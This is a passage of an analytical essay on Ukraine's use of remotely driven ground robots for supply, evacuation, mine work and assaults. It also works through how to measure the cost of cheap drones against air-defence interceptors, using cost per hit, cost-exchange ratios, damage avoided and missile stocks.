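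Driving a robot to the front is slow, tiring work. Many early models had a control range of 2 to 5 kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the kill zone. One unit reported that a Termit, a common tracked model, made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, almost five hours a trip. Operators switch between radio, Starlink, fibre-optic cable and relay drones depending on terrain and jamming.

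Jorge Rivero, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes spending nearly 40 minutes edging a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan in 2013. None of its four cameras clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres to switch between them. His team's missions failed most often because the robot lost its signal behind a building or in a ditch. Ukrainian drivers have the same trouble over much longer distances, and their Starlink connections can be too slow for clear video. Since mid-2026, Russia has also used dedicated jammers against Starlink's frequencies. If the video cuts out, the driver may lose the robot in a crater or on an open road.

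Soldiers still have to load and unload the robots by hand, so infantrymen have to leave their shelter whenever a delivery arrives. The Kyiv School of Economics Institute lists automatic loading and unloading among the next things to develop. Behind the front, Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of 10 to 12 people who repair robots, make spare parts and change radio frequencies, often within hours. They also modify new robots for local conditions, since a model that works on city streets may fail in dense woodland.

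### Evacuating the wounded

The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and the dead. The robots replace stretcher teams, who would otherwise have to cross the same ground twice.

Evacuation by ground robot can be slow and dangerous. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a robot called Bizon to collect a wounded soldier about 12 kilometres away. The round trip took 12 hours, an average of 2 kilometres an hour, though this type of robot can reach 15. An FPV drone hit it on the way and its operators briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

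In autumn 2025, a severely wounded soldier lay close to Russian positions for 33 days. According to Bidochko (2026), in *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*, Ukraine sent seven robots for him, and mines, drones and small-arms fire destroyed six. The seventh was also damaged but completed the 64-kilometre trip and brought him back in an armoured capsule. Judged by equipment losses, the rescue was a disaster. Bidochko points out that post-Soviet armies inherited this way of judging, in which officers must sign for each vehicle and explain its loss, while the supply of men is assumed to renew itself. Ukraine now puts saving people ahead of saving equipment because it can order more robots but not more medics.

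An evacuation robot carries no medic, so nobody can tighten a tourniquet that slips during a 12-hour ride. Someone at the position usually has to give first aid and get the casualty into the capsule. A wounded soldier who is alone must be conscious and able to climb in unaided.

### Laying and clearing mines

Ground robots suit mine work because they can carry much more than a small drone and the job is very dangerous for engineers. An operator drives a minelayer along a chosen line and releases the mines by remote control. The Ukrainian company Rovertec makes a mine-clearing robot called Zmiy for roughly $20,000. The Modern War Institute reports that it clears 7,000 square metres a day, about one football pitch, and can keep pace with an infantry assault at 4 kilometres an hour.

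The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the robot clears for only a small part of the day. At 4 kilometres an hour, it would clear 7,000 square metres in under two hours even if its path were only one metre wide. Presumably it covers much less ground when the mines are dense or it has to stop for repairs. Loss rates for this work are not available, though it involves driving into mines. Engineers still have to choose the route, load the minelayer and record where the mines are, to protect their own infantry and the people who will farm the land later.

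Operators load some robots with anti-tank mines and drive them on one-way missions into trenches or bunkers, where a charge too heavy for a quadcopter can destroy the whole position. Kupriianov described a large bomber drone dropping a small robot of this type behind Russian positions, so it did not have to cross the front line by ground.

### Holding a position

In late 2025, Ukrainian officers said that a single robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days while its operators worked remotely. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* quotes Mykola Zinkevych of the Third Army Corps as saying that "only the UGV system was present at the position".

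The robot needed maintenance and fresh ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times in 45 days. Each time, either people came to the robot or it left its position for a while. The robot still spared infantrymen six weeks in a trench under drone attack, though whoever reloaded it had to make regular short trips.

A machine gun with a camera can stop soldiers from crossing the ground in front of it, but it can't check a noise in the next cellar or dig itself a better shelter, and it may miss two men crawling past outside its field of view. The Atlantic Council concludes that drones cannot replace infantry. Still, a robot that holds a trench for six weeks shows that an operator several kilometres away can do the part of an infantryman's work that consists of staying in position and shooting at whoever approaches.

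Armed robots also guard supply routes. According to CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth*, Ukrainian crews increasingly use them to shoot the Russian drones that lie in wait beside roads.

### Attacking and taking prisoners

The first well-documented attack without infantry took place in December 2024 near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, and involved dozens of ground robots and FPV drones. Some ground robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns, while the FPV drones attacked from above. The attack destroyed the Russian positions, and the surviving robots returned behind Ukrainian lines. CSIS reports that soldiers steered all the machines remotely. The raid succeeded without putting any infantry at risk, but the robots did not have to hold the ground afterwards.

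Ukraine has since made dozens of attacks with armed robots, according to UNITED24 Media. By April 2026 the robots had captured a Russian position, though RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) warned in its headline against fears of "real-life Terminators". In July, a sea drone landed a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. Ukrainian commandos had made a similar landing two years earlier.

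The largest reported attack was near Lyman and became public on 6 November 2026. Russian Telegram channels said the Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed ground robots. According to their list, relayed in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, two robots had automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two AT-4 anti-tank launchers each, and eight were meant to drive up to Russian positions and explode. An AT-4 fires once, so the 18 robots had 36 shots in total and nobody there to reload them.

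According to 24 Канал's *Тривожний дзвіночок* (2026), the Russians said their reconnaissance spotted the robots, and FPV and bomber drones then stopped them. *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (24 Канал, 2026), which gives the Ukrainian side, stressed that Ukraine lost no soldiers and called the assault the first ever made by robots alone, although the one at Lyptsi came almost two years earlier. Nearly every detail comes from the Russian side, which had an interest in reporting a victory. But the Russian writers also called the attack a worrying sign, which they had less reason to invent. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the Russian drones won but thinks it won't matter much, because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might get through.

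That may be too optimistic. Six weeks earlier, in the same sector, Ukrainian armoured vehicles with people inside had reached heavily fortified Russian lines without coming under drone attack. They were part of Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive in which the corps says it retook 277 square kilometres. ISW took this as a sign that Ukraine had gained the advantage in drones there (Zoria, 2026, *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight*). Ground robots also took part, including those of the NC13 strike unit. Tucha (2026) interviewed the unit's commander in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. These two cases suggest that an attack's success depends more on whether the defender's drones are flying than on whether the attacking vehicles have crews. Slow ground robots are easy targets when many FPV drones are flying, and sending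 more robots only helps if the defender runs out of drones first.

Robots have also helped to take prisoners. In July 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade said that it had used only drones and ground robots in an operation that ended with Russian soldiers surrendering and no Ukrainian casualties, according to the Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield*. One captured Russian, whom CSIS quotes, had seen only drones on the battlefield and first met Ukrainian soldiers when he surrendered. A drone pilot can show a prisoner where to go, but people still have to search and guard him. People also have to check the dugouts in any position that robots capture.

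### How many robots are lost

Ukraine counts only completed missions, so its monthly total leaves out any robot that a mine destroys on the way out. CEPA describes roads to Kostiantynivka littered with wrecked supply robots. Rivero names Russian drones as the main cause of losses.

Maksym Vasylchenko, head of the manufacturer Tencore, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day, or 60 to 150 a month. The brigade probably used robots heavily, because an average unit completed only about 64 missions in January, and no army could long sustain losing a robot or more for each successful trip. If the brigade made 1,000 to 1,500 trips a month, an estimate based on the 3rd Assault Brigade's tonnage, it was losing a robot on roughly 4 to 15 per cent of them. This is only a rough range, because the loss and trip figures may come from different brigades.

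Ukraine can sustain this as long as deliveries keep growing. Its industry supplied 15,000 ground robots in 2025, over seven times as many as in 2024. By the end of July 2026, the Defence Ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 that year.

Russia also uses ground robots, with at least 32 known models, but on a smaller scale. Ukrainian offices give different figures for its losses. Ukrinform's *Підрозділи безпілотних систем цьогоріч уразили понад 4000 російських НРК* (2026) reports a Defence Ministry figure of 4,073 destroyed or disabled between January and 23 November 2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 24, 2026* (2026) gives the General Staff's total since February 2022 as 3,217. Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026) includes both counts. They can't be measuring the same thing,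 because the larger one covers less than eleven months and the smaller one almost five years.

The Defence Ministry counts strikes filmed and logged in Delta, including those that disabled a robot without destroying it. It may therefore count a robot more than once if the Russians repair it and it is hit again, or if two crews hit it. The General Staff may require better proof that a robot is beyond repair, or it may have started counting robots late. In November the Delta count grew by about 11 a day, while the General Staff added four on 23 November. A single day is weak evidence, but the gap suggests that the General Staff is stricter, since a late start alone would not lower its current daily figure.

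*More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gives monthly totals of Russian ground robots struck by drones, from 215 in March to 511 in August. Russia may have used more robots over those months, or Ukrainian crews may have become better at finding them. The ministry argues that each loss pushes Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs instead, which exposes them to the same drones.

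### What infantry do now

In some sectors, no more than 12 Ukrainian soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front, according to Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*. Evenly spaced, they would be 400 to 800 metres apart. In practice they hide in twos and threes, and drones, mines, sensors and artillery have to cover the wider gaps between them. Near Lyman in late November, the Russians were still trying to slip through these gaps in groups of two to four, a Ukrainian brigade told Vivdych (2026), in *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*.

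Many front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the people they are supposed to have, and some have 30 per cent. Much of the work machines have taken over is therefore work the army had no infantrymen to do, so the machines did not displace them. If Ukraine had 100,000 more infantry, commanders would probably keep their supply robots, because trucks would be no safer, but they might put people back into some of the empty trenches.

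Infantrymen mostly hide and keep watch, and their work has become lonelier and in some ways harder. Some have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. In 2024, the average age of front-line soldiers was 43 to 45.

Some jobs still require a person to walk into a building. Two-person scouting teams search houses while Russian drones hunt for them, and may spend hours under cover. One commander said their work now includes dealing with Russian infiltrators and clearing positions. A drone pilot may see a man enter a ruin but be unable to tell whether he is alone, is wounded or has already left through the back.

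### Drone crews as targets

Many people who once served in the trenches, or would have before machines took over jobs there, now work in drone crews. The pilot flies the drone, while a navigator beside the pilot follows the route on a map and on video from a reconnaissance drone, and talks to the command post. A technician prepares batteries, radios and explosives. On longer flights, a separate crew may operate a relay drone. Ground robots also need drivers and mechanics, and often a drone pilot to watch the road from above.

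These crews are among the most valuable targets at the front. Killing an FPV team prevents the attacks it would have made before a trained replacement arrived. Enemy crews search for a control station's radio signals and for rooftop antennas. They also follow supply vehicles or returning drones to the cellars where the pilots sit. Pilots therefore put their antennas some distance away and stay underground, but they still have to bring in drones and explosives by road, where they are easiest to kill.

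Russia's best-known unit for this work is Rubicon, a drone centre that its Defence Ministry set up in 2024. Rubicon's crews target Ukrainian drone teams and supply routes ahead of ordinary infantry. The centre also tests new equipment and trains other Russian units, so its methods have spread widely. Ukraine hunts Russian drone crews for the same reasons.

A drone pilot 10 kilometres from the enemy may still be in more danger than a rifleman whom nobody has noticed. When an army reports that it has moved soldiers from the trenches into drone crews, that doesn't mean all of them are safe.

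Most research on stress among drone crews concerns Americans who flew large Predator and Reaper aircraft over Iraq and Afghanistan, and it may considerably understate the stress on FPV pilots in Ukraine. US Air Force surveys found that long hours, rotating shifts and understaffing were common causes of distress, and that a small minority of crew members had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Those crews watched people die on a screen, but they worked at bases the enemy couldn't reach, and most could go home after a shift. FPV pilots in Ukraine see their targets from much closer, often in the last second before impact, while other pilots are trying to kill them. CSIS lists fatigue and psychological stress among the reasons Ukraine's military wants software to take over more of the work.

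### Points for recorded missions

Ukraine rewards its drone and robot units with "e-points". A unit that destroys a target or completes a robot mission records it in Delta. Specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, check the videos of strikes, and the unit earns points based on what it did. It can spend them on drones, ground robots and jammers in an online shop, the Brave1 Market. By the end of July 2026, units had used points to order ground robots worth almost 1.9 billion hryvnias (a little over $40 million).

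The scheme has practical advantages. Equipment goes to units that have shown they can use it, and they choose what to buy, so a brigade in a forest can order something different from one in a city. Commanders also get a far more detailed record of the fighting than paper reports would give. The government can change the points for a target when its priorities change. Adding ground-robot missions gave units a reason to invest in supply, which makes less exciting video than strikes on tanks.

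Crews may also start to choose missions for the points. A pilot might attack a truck in clear view instead of a suspected command post under trees because the truck is easier to record well, even though the command post may matter more. A crew may earn points for striking a stopped vehicle that another crew damaged but did not destroy. Where several units cover the same road, each has a reason to strike before the others, even when waiting would bring a better target. Units in quiet sectors earn less because they have less to film, while units that already have plenty of drones can use them to earn more.

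Supply missions create a simpler incentive. If a unit earned points per mission, it could triple its count by splitting a 300-kilogram load into three trips. Smaller loads can also be sensible, since one hit then destroys less. Tonnes delivered and hours of exposure avoided, which Bidochko lists among the better measures, would better show whether robots were doing more.

The same incentives affect the statistics. Video and outside checks make it hard to invent a strike, which is a large improvement on the claims of earlier wars. But checkers can only judge what units submit, and units have more reason to submit successes than failures. As more units join the scheme, missions that used to go unrecorded enter the totals. This may explain some of the increase from 7,511 robot missions to 31,398, but it is impossible to work out how much because the monthly count leaves out loads, losses and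 trip lengths.

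## How to measure the cost advantage of a cheap drone

Arguments about cheap drones often compare the price of a Shahed, roughly $35,000, with that of the Patriot missile used to shoot it down, roughly $4 million. In March 2026, when this comparison was widespread, Phenomenal World (2026) questioned its accuracy because analysts' estimates of the drone's price are so unscientific. Even with exact prices, a commander could not tell from them whether to fire, nor could a finance minister tell which side will run short first.

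Those questions need different calculations. Cost per hit is what the attacker pays for each target struck. The cost-exchange ratio compares what the two sides spend when a defender stops a weapon. A commander deciding whether to shoot needs to know how much damage the shot is likely to prevent and how many interceptors (the missiles or drones used to stop incoming weapons) will be left afterwards. People often calculate one of these and draw a conclusion that depends on another.

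### What an FPV hit costs

The formula for the attacker is short:

*cost per hit = price of one weapon ÷ share of weapons that hit*

Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during six months with a Ukrainian FPV drone team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025 (*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, 2025). In 43 per cent of sorties, the drone reached the right target and its charge exploded. Each sortie used about $500 of equipment, so a hit cost about $1,160 ($500 ÷ 0.43).

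Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of the sorties. In about 10 per cent, the drone hit but the charge failed to explode. Ukrainian jamming that the team had not been warned about accounted for about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 per cent. Flat batteries, trees, power lines and misses accounted for roughly another 10 per cent. If the drones lost to enemy jamming had hit as often as the rest, the hit rate would have been 62 per cent and each hit would have cost about $800.

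A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming, but with 10 kilometres of cable it cost about twice as much as the radio-controlled drone at the time. At $1,000, it would have needed an 86 per cent hit rate to match the radio-controlled drone's cost per hit. Crews still had good reason to want fibre, because it let them fly when jamming grounded every other drone.

Jajcay also gives a lower success rate, 20 to 30 per cent, which includes missions that commanders requested but the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming. Dividing a drone's $500 price by 25 per cent would give $2,000 per successful strike, which is too high because it includes the price of drones the team did not launch and still has. The lower rate is useful for measuring how often commanders who asked for a strike got one.

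However, the cost per hit should include some drones that never flew. About a quarter of the team's drones had a fault that prevented take-off, and the team often had to strip these for parts. If it had written off all of them, it would have bought four drones for every three it flew, and a hit would have cost about $1,550. The real figure is probably between $1,160 and $1,550, unless Jajcay's $500 already allows for the faulty drones.

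The result also depends on what counts as a hit. The team flew most of its missions against targets that a mortar or a bomb from a reusable drone had already struck. Fewer than a tenth of missions were successful strikes that only an FPV drone could have made, so each of those strikes cost more than $5,000.

Jajcay argues that mortars, at under $100 a shell, would usually have been the better choice, but gives no hit rate for them. An FPV hit cost $1,160, which would buy at least 11 mortar shells, so the mortar is cheaper if it needs 11 or fewer shells per hit. It probably needs no more than that against a stationary vehicle that the same crew has just hit. The comparison is also dated, because Jajcay could not remember striking a single target beyond mortar range, whereas crews now regularly strike vehicles 20 kilometres away, which no mortar can reach.

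Armoured vehicles are much more expensive to disable. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, cites data from Ukrainian special operators showing that disabling a Russian vehicle with heavy anti-drone protection takes 10 to 15 FPV drones on average. At about $1,200 a drone, that costs $12,000 to $18,000.

The article also models attacks on protected vehicles when the enemy has good defences. On its assumptions, 19 per cent of FPV attacks disable the target, against 47 per cent for a loitering munition, a purpose-built military drone that can wait over an area before it dives. The FPV drone costs €1,000 and the munition €35,000. Dividing price by success rate gives about €5,300 and €74,500 per vehicle disabled, so the munition costs 35 times as much to buy but only 14 times as much per success. To disable 450 vehicles,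 a force would need about 2,400 FPV drones or 960 munitions. The FPV drones are still far cheaper, but someone has to carry each one forward and a skilled pilot has to fly it. That may be easier for an army with good roads behind it than for marines on a remote island.

### What a Shahed hit costs

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* gives the best-known calculation for the Shahed, using Ukrainian air force reports on more than 14,700 one-way attack drones launched between September 2022 and December 2024. About 10 per cent reached their targets, so at $35,000 a drone, each target struck cost $35,000 ÷ 0.10, or $350,000. The cheapest missile by this measure, the Kh-22 cruise missile, got through 94.6 per cent of the time and cost Russia about $1 million per target struck.

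A Kh-22 also carries about 2,200 pounds of payload, compared with the Shahed's 110. The missile costs about $450 per pound delivered to a target, and the drone about $3,200. A small warhead is enough to wreck a transformer, so the Shahed is the cheaper weapon for that job. It might take many Shaheds to do what one Kh-22 does to a large, solid building.

The $35,000 price is the midpoint between the lowest estimate, $20,000, and the more commonly cited $50,000. CSIS called it conservatively high, but some other estimates are well above it. A British analyst who inspected a captured drone's components in 2022 estimated about $80,000. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian military intelligence put the figure at about $70,000, and that Ukrainian analysts consider $50,000 to $70,000 realistic.

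Leaked documents give much higher numbers. According to TWZ's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?*, Iran first asked Russia for $375,000 a drone, then came down to $290,000 for an order of 2,000 or $193,000 for an order of 6,000. These were sale prices to a country at war, and the same documents projected that a drone made entirely in Russia would cost about $48,800. Kyiv Independent's *How much does a Russian drone attack on Ukraine cost?* (2025) notes that the right figure depends partly on whether one wants the original price or the replacement cost. For attacks today, the replacement cost makes sense, since Russia cannot get back what it paid Iran in 2022.

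The hit rate has changed even more than the price estimates. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that 3.4 per cent of the drones hit in January 2025 and 17.3 per cent in December. If the price stayed at $35,000, the cost per hit fell from just over $1 million, as much as a hit by a Kh-22, to about $203,000. *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (CSIS, 2025) found a hit rate close to 20 per cent, which would make the cost per hit about $175,000.

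In every month of Anokhin's table, the number of "hits" equals launches minus interceptions, so a drone that got past the defences and crashed in a field counts as a hit. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counts unintercepted drones and hits separately. In April 2026, it recorded 722 drones that Ukraine failed to intercept and 595 targets hit. If the proportion was similar in December 2025, each actual hit cost about a fifth more than Anokhin's figures imply.

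Russia launches cheap imitation drones with its Shaheds as decoys, to distract the defenders and use up their ammunition. Most carry no explosive, though some have a small charge. The Kyiv Independent puts their price in the low thousands of dollars. A Ukrainian air force spokesman said in 2025 that they might make up almost half of all drones launched. Counting a decoy as a failed $35,000 Shahed makes the campaign look more expensive and less successful than it is.

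In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 drones, of which 3,065 were strike drones. Leaving out the decoys raises the hit rate from 17.3 to 28.9 per cent and lowers the cost per hit from $203,000 to $121,000. This slightly understates the cost, because Russia also paid for the decoys, which helped the strike drones get through. Including the decoys at an assumed $3,000 each raises the cost per hit to about $128,000. The table gives the same calculation for other Shahed prices, treating every drone that got through as a hit.

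| Assumed price of a Shahed | Cost per hit if decoys cost the same | Cost per hit if decoys cost $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $116,000 | $76,000 |
| $35,000 | $203,000 | $128,000 |
| $50,000 | $290,000 | $180,000 |
| $70,000 | $405,000 | $249,000 |

Estimates for one month of one campaign differ by a factor of five, depending on which defensible assumptions one makes. All of them are well below the $1 million for a Kh-22, so CSIS's ranking is still right, although its $350,000 figure does not hold up.

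### The newest figures, and the jets

The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) is more useful than most official counts because it leaves out decoys. Russia launched 6,473 strike drones in October 2026 and Ukraine destroyed 4,859. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 drones shot down in the categories that include Shaheds, Gerberas (which are similar to Shaheds but cheaper) and decoys. The difference suggests that nearly a third of the 7,143 were Gerberas or decoys.

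Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of the propeller-driven Shaheds that month. With 11 per cent getting through, each hit cost Russia about $318,000 at CSIS's price per drone, or $545,000 at $60,000 per drone. The propeller-driven Shahed therefore cost about as much per hit as in CSIS's study, or more, after costing much less in 2025.

Russia responded by switching to jet-powered drones. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) explains that Russia fielded them in large numbers because its older drones had become ineffective, but that the new ones apparently cost several times as much to make. Hoffmann's *Cheap, Fast, and Mass-Produced* (2026) describes them as a third tier between cheap drones and expensive missiles, and reports that they made up half or more of some raids.

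There is no reliable price for a jet Geran, but its break-even price relative to a propeller drone can be calculated from the share of each that gets through. In October Ukraine stopped 66 per cent of the jets, so 34 per cent got through, compared with 11 per cent of the propeller drones. A jet was therefore the cheaper way to get a drone through if it cost less than about 3.1 times as much as a propeller drone.

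That limit has since fallen. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine had stopped only 55 per cent of the jets in September. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 2,809 jets launched in night attacks in November. Ukraine shot down 2,062 of them, or 73 per cent, and 89 per cent of the other drones, some of which were decoys. In the last full week of November, Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of the jets and 91 per cent of the others, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). At those rates, a jet is worth buying only if it costs less than about two and a half times as much as a propeller drone. If "several times" means three or more, Russia now pays more per hit with the jets than with the drones they replaced.

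Between September and late November, the share of jet drones getting through fell from 45 to 23 per cent, so the cost of each success nearly doubled even if the price of a drone stayed the same. That cost could fall again, since CSIS found that Russia modifies the Geran within weeks in response to Ukrainian defences. Any estimate of cost per hit should therefore include its date.

A monthly average also hides large differences between nights. On 11 December 2025, by Anokhin's count, 45 per cent of the drones got through. On the night of 26–27 December, when Russia launched 519 drones alongside missiles, fewer than 5 per cent did. On nights like that, the drones' more important purpose is to exhaust the air defences so that missiles can get through. If a missile then destroys a power station, the drones helped cause the damage, but the formula counts nearly all of them as wasted money.

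### The cost-exchange ratio

Cost per hit leaves out what the defender spends. The cost-exchange ratio includes it:

*cost-exchange ratio = what the defender spends to stop one weapon ÷ what that weapon cost the attacker*

Air-defence crews may fire two missiles at one target in case the first misses. Two Patriots at $4 million each cost about 229 times as much as a $35,000 drone ($8,000,000 ÷ $35,000) and about 2,667 times as much as a $3,000 decoy.

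The cost ratio depends mostly on what the defender uses to stop the drone. Stopping one jet Geran can cost anything from $2,000 to $4 million (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*). If a $2,000 interceptor drone brings down a $35,000 Shahed, the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is about 0.06 to 1, which favors the defender. Heavy machine guns and false satellite signals can also stop a drone cheaply. CSIS did not calculate an exchange ratio for Ukraine because its data were not specific enough.

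A few expensive shots can largely determine the cost ratio for a whole campaign. Suppose a defender stops 95 Shaheds with one $2,000 interceptor drone each, and five more with two Patriots each. The interceptor drones cost $190,000 and the Patriots $40 million. The 100 Shaheds cost $3.5 million, so the overall ratio is about 11.5 to 1 against the defender, even though the defender spent far less than the attacker on 95 of the 100 interceptions. The ratio depends most on how often a drone reaches a place where the defender has nothing cheaper than a Patriot to fire.

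The ratio can help show which side would run out of money first if both carried on in the same way, but only if each side's budget is also known. A defender with three times the attacker's budget can keep spending twice as much as the attacker indefinitely. The simple ratio also leaves out radars, crews' wages and everything else a defender has to pay for before the first shot.

A more basic limitation is that the ratio does not depend on what the drone was about to hit. It is 229 to 1 whether the drone was heading for a hospital or an empty field.

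### The damage a shot prevents

A commander with a drone on the radar needs a different calculation. Firing is worthwhile if:

*price of the interceptor < chance that it kills the drone × chance that the drone would otherwise hit × damage from a hit*

If a $4 million missile has a 0.9 chance of destroying a drone that would otherwise have a 0.8 chance of hitting its target, firing the missile reduces the chance of a hit by 0.72. Dividing $4 million by 0.72 gives about $5.6 million, so the missile is worth firing if a hit would do more damage than that, regardless of the drone's price.

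By the same reasoning, a second missile is often hard to justify. If the crew fires both at once, the second matters only in the one case in ten where the first misses. If the two missiles' chances are independent, the second adds 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, to the chance of a kill, so it pays for itself only when a hit would do more than about $56 million of damage. If the crew has time to see whether the first missile missed before firing again, the threshold for the second drops to $5.6 million, the same as for the first. Early detection saves money by giving the crew this time, even if it doesn't improve the missile.

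Other defences further along the drone's route also affect whether a Patriot is worth firing. Suppose that cheap guns near the target would stop 85 per cent of the drones that reach them. The drone's chance of hitting then falls from 0.8 to 0.12, and the Patriot is worth firing only if the target is worth more than about $37 million. Having the guns makes it sensible to hold back the missile, even against many drones that will miss without the guns having to fire.

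CSIS makes a similar-looking comparison that answers a different question. It compares the price of an AIM-9X, slightly over $1 million, with the $350,000 Russia pays per target struck. The AIM-9X is an American missile that Ukraine can fire from its NASAMS air-defence system. CSIS concludes that firing one at a Shahed loses more than $600,000 of value, but firing one at a cruise missile such as the Kh-22 is cost-effective.

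The $350,000 is what Russia would have to spend, on average, to replace the lost hit. Subtracting it from the interceptor's price shows whether preventing a hit costs more than attempting another, which matters in a long contest between two budgets. The difference does not show whether Ukraine should fire, because it leaves out the damage a hit would do. With the probabilities above, a $1 million interceptor is worthwhile if a hit would do more than about $1.4 million of damage, and many targets in a city are worth more than that.

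The CSIS comparison can make shooting down drones look less worthwhile when there is more reason to do it. In January 2025, when few drones got through, Russia's cost per hit was about $1 million, so firing an AIM-9X would have roughly broken even. By December, drones were five times as likely to get through, which is a reason to shoot at more of them. But the cost per hit had fallen to about $203,000, so the same shot would have "lost" about $800,000.

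The least reliable part of the damage calculation is the estimate of the damage itself. A crew rarely knows exactly where a drone is heading, and a Geran with a camera and a radio can change course. Someone also has to decide how to count lives, or a night without heating across a district. The harm from one hit also depends on earlier hits. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* (2026) describes how Russia repeatedly attacks the same substations, which uses up spare parts and slows repairs, so a third hit may do more harm than the first.

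Counting drone hits does not show whether civilians are safer. Fewer drones were getting through in the spring of 2026, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, but in May at least 274 Ukrainian civilians died and 1,763 were injured, the worst month in four years. Missiles presumably contributed to those casualties.

### How long the missiles last

A price assumes that the buyer can get another one. For air-defence missiles that can take a long time, so a commander also has to watch the stock:

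*months until the stock runs out = interceptors in store ÷ (interceptors fired per month − interceptors delivered per month)*

If a defender has 200 missiles, fires 60 a month and receives 20, its stock shrinks by 40 a month and lasts five months. More money doesn't change that unless a factory can deliver missiles sooner. If the defender fires no more than it receives, the stock never runs out.

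An interceptor fired at a drone cannot be used against a more dangerous target that arrives before it is replaced. The full cost of firing it is therefore its price plus the damage the defender can expect from being one interceptor short until then. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that, in that time, the battery will face a ballistic missile with nothing left to fire, and that the missile would do $50 million of damage. With the same probabilities as before, being one interceptor short costs 0.3 × 0.72 × $50 million, or $10.8 million. Firing the $4 million interceptor therefore costs $14.8 million in total, and is justified only if the drone threatens more than about $20.6 million of damage.

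If stocks are full and deliveries are regular, the extra cost is close to zero. Firing the same missile at the same drone can therefore make sense for one country but be reckless for another with fewer missiles.

Production rates explain why the extra cost is often large. In its study of strikes up to the end of 2024, CSIS put American production at 48 PAC-3s, the main Patriot interceptor, and 137 AIM-9X missiles a month. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 3,000 jet-powered Geran drones a month (Aris, 2026, *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*). American production may have grown since the CSIS study, but 48 PAC-3s a month would stop fewer than 2 per cent of those drones, even if the missiles were free.

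Patriots are also among the few weapons that can stop ballistic missiles. In April 2026 Ukraine's interception rate against ballistic missiles fell to 17 per cent, which the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung links to a shortage of PAC-3 interceptors after the fighting over Iran. Ukraine reported shooting down only 11 ballistic missiles in October, and its armed forces again asked for better defences. A Patriot used on a drone earlier in the year would have been very valuable against these missiles.

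Attackers also draw on stocks, and Angelica Evans, an analyst at ISW, told the Kyiv Independent that comparing Russia's launches with its production was more helpful than putting a dollar figure on an attack. Russia launched 903 Shaheds and decoys over three nights in May 2025. Its factories, reportedly making about 100 a day, could replace them in about nine days, but its missiles took much longer to replace.

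Launch and production figures match less well for Russia's jet drones. Ukraine's October figures imply that Russia launched about 4,000, a thousand more than the estimated monthly output. Either production had risen since August or Russia was using up a reserve. Owl Insight's lower November figure would fit a shrinking reserve, but it covers only night attacks, so the two months are not fully comparable. Russia also intends to make more jet drones. Zelensky said in September that internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

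### One drone, four answers

Suppose a Shahed is heading for a substation, where a hit would do $20 million of damage. The only weapon in range is a Patriot, and the crew has time to fire one missile. The prices and probabilities are the same as above.

| Measure | Calculation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hit | $350,000 for $20 million of damage | Russia gains by launching |
| Cost-exchange ratio | $4 million ÷ $35,000 = 114 to 1 | The defender loses money by firing |
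| Damage avoided | 0.72 × $20 million = $14.4 million saved, for $4 million | Fire |
| Stock | $14.4 million saved, at a true cost of $14.8 million | Hold fire |

All four calculations are correct. The crew should follow the last one, because it includes everything in the damage calculation plus the value of saving the missile for later. The margin against firing is only $400,000, so a slightly more valuable target, or news that a delivery is due next week, would make it right to fire.

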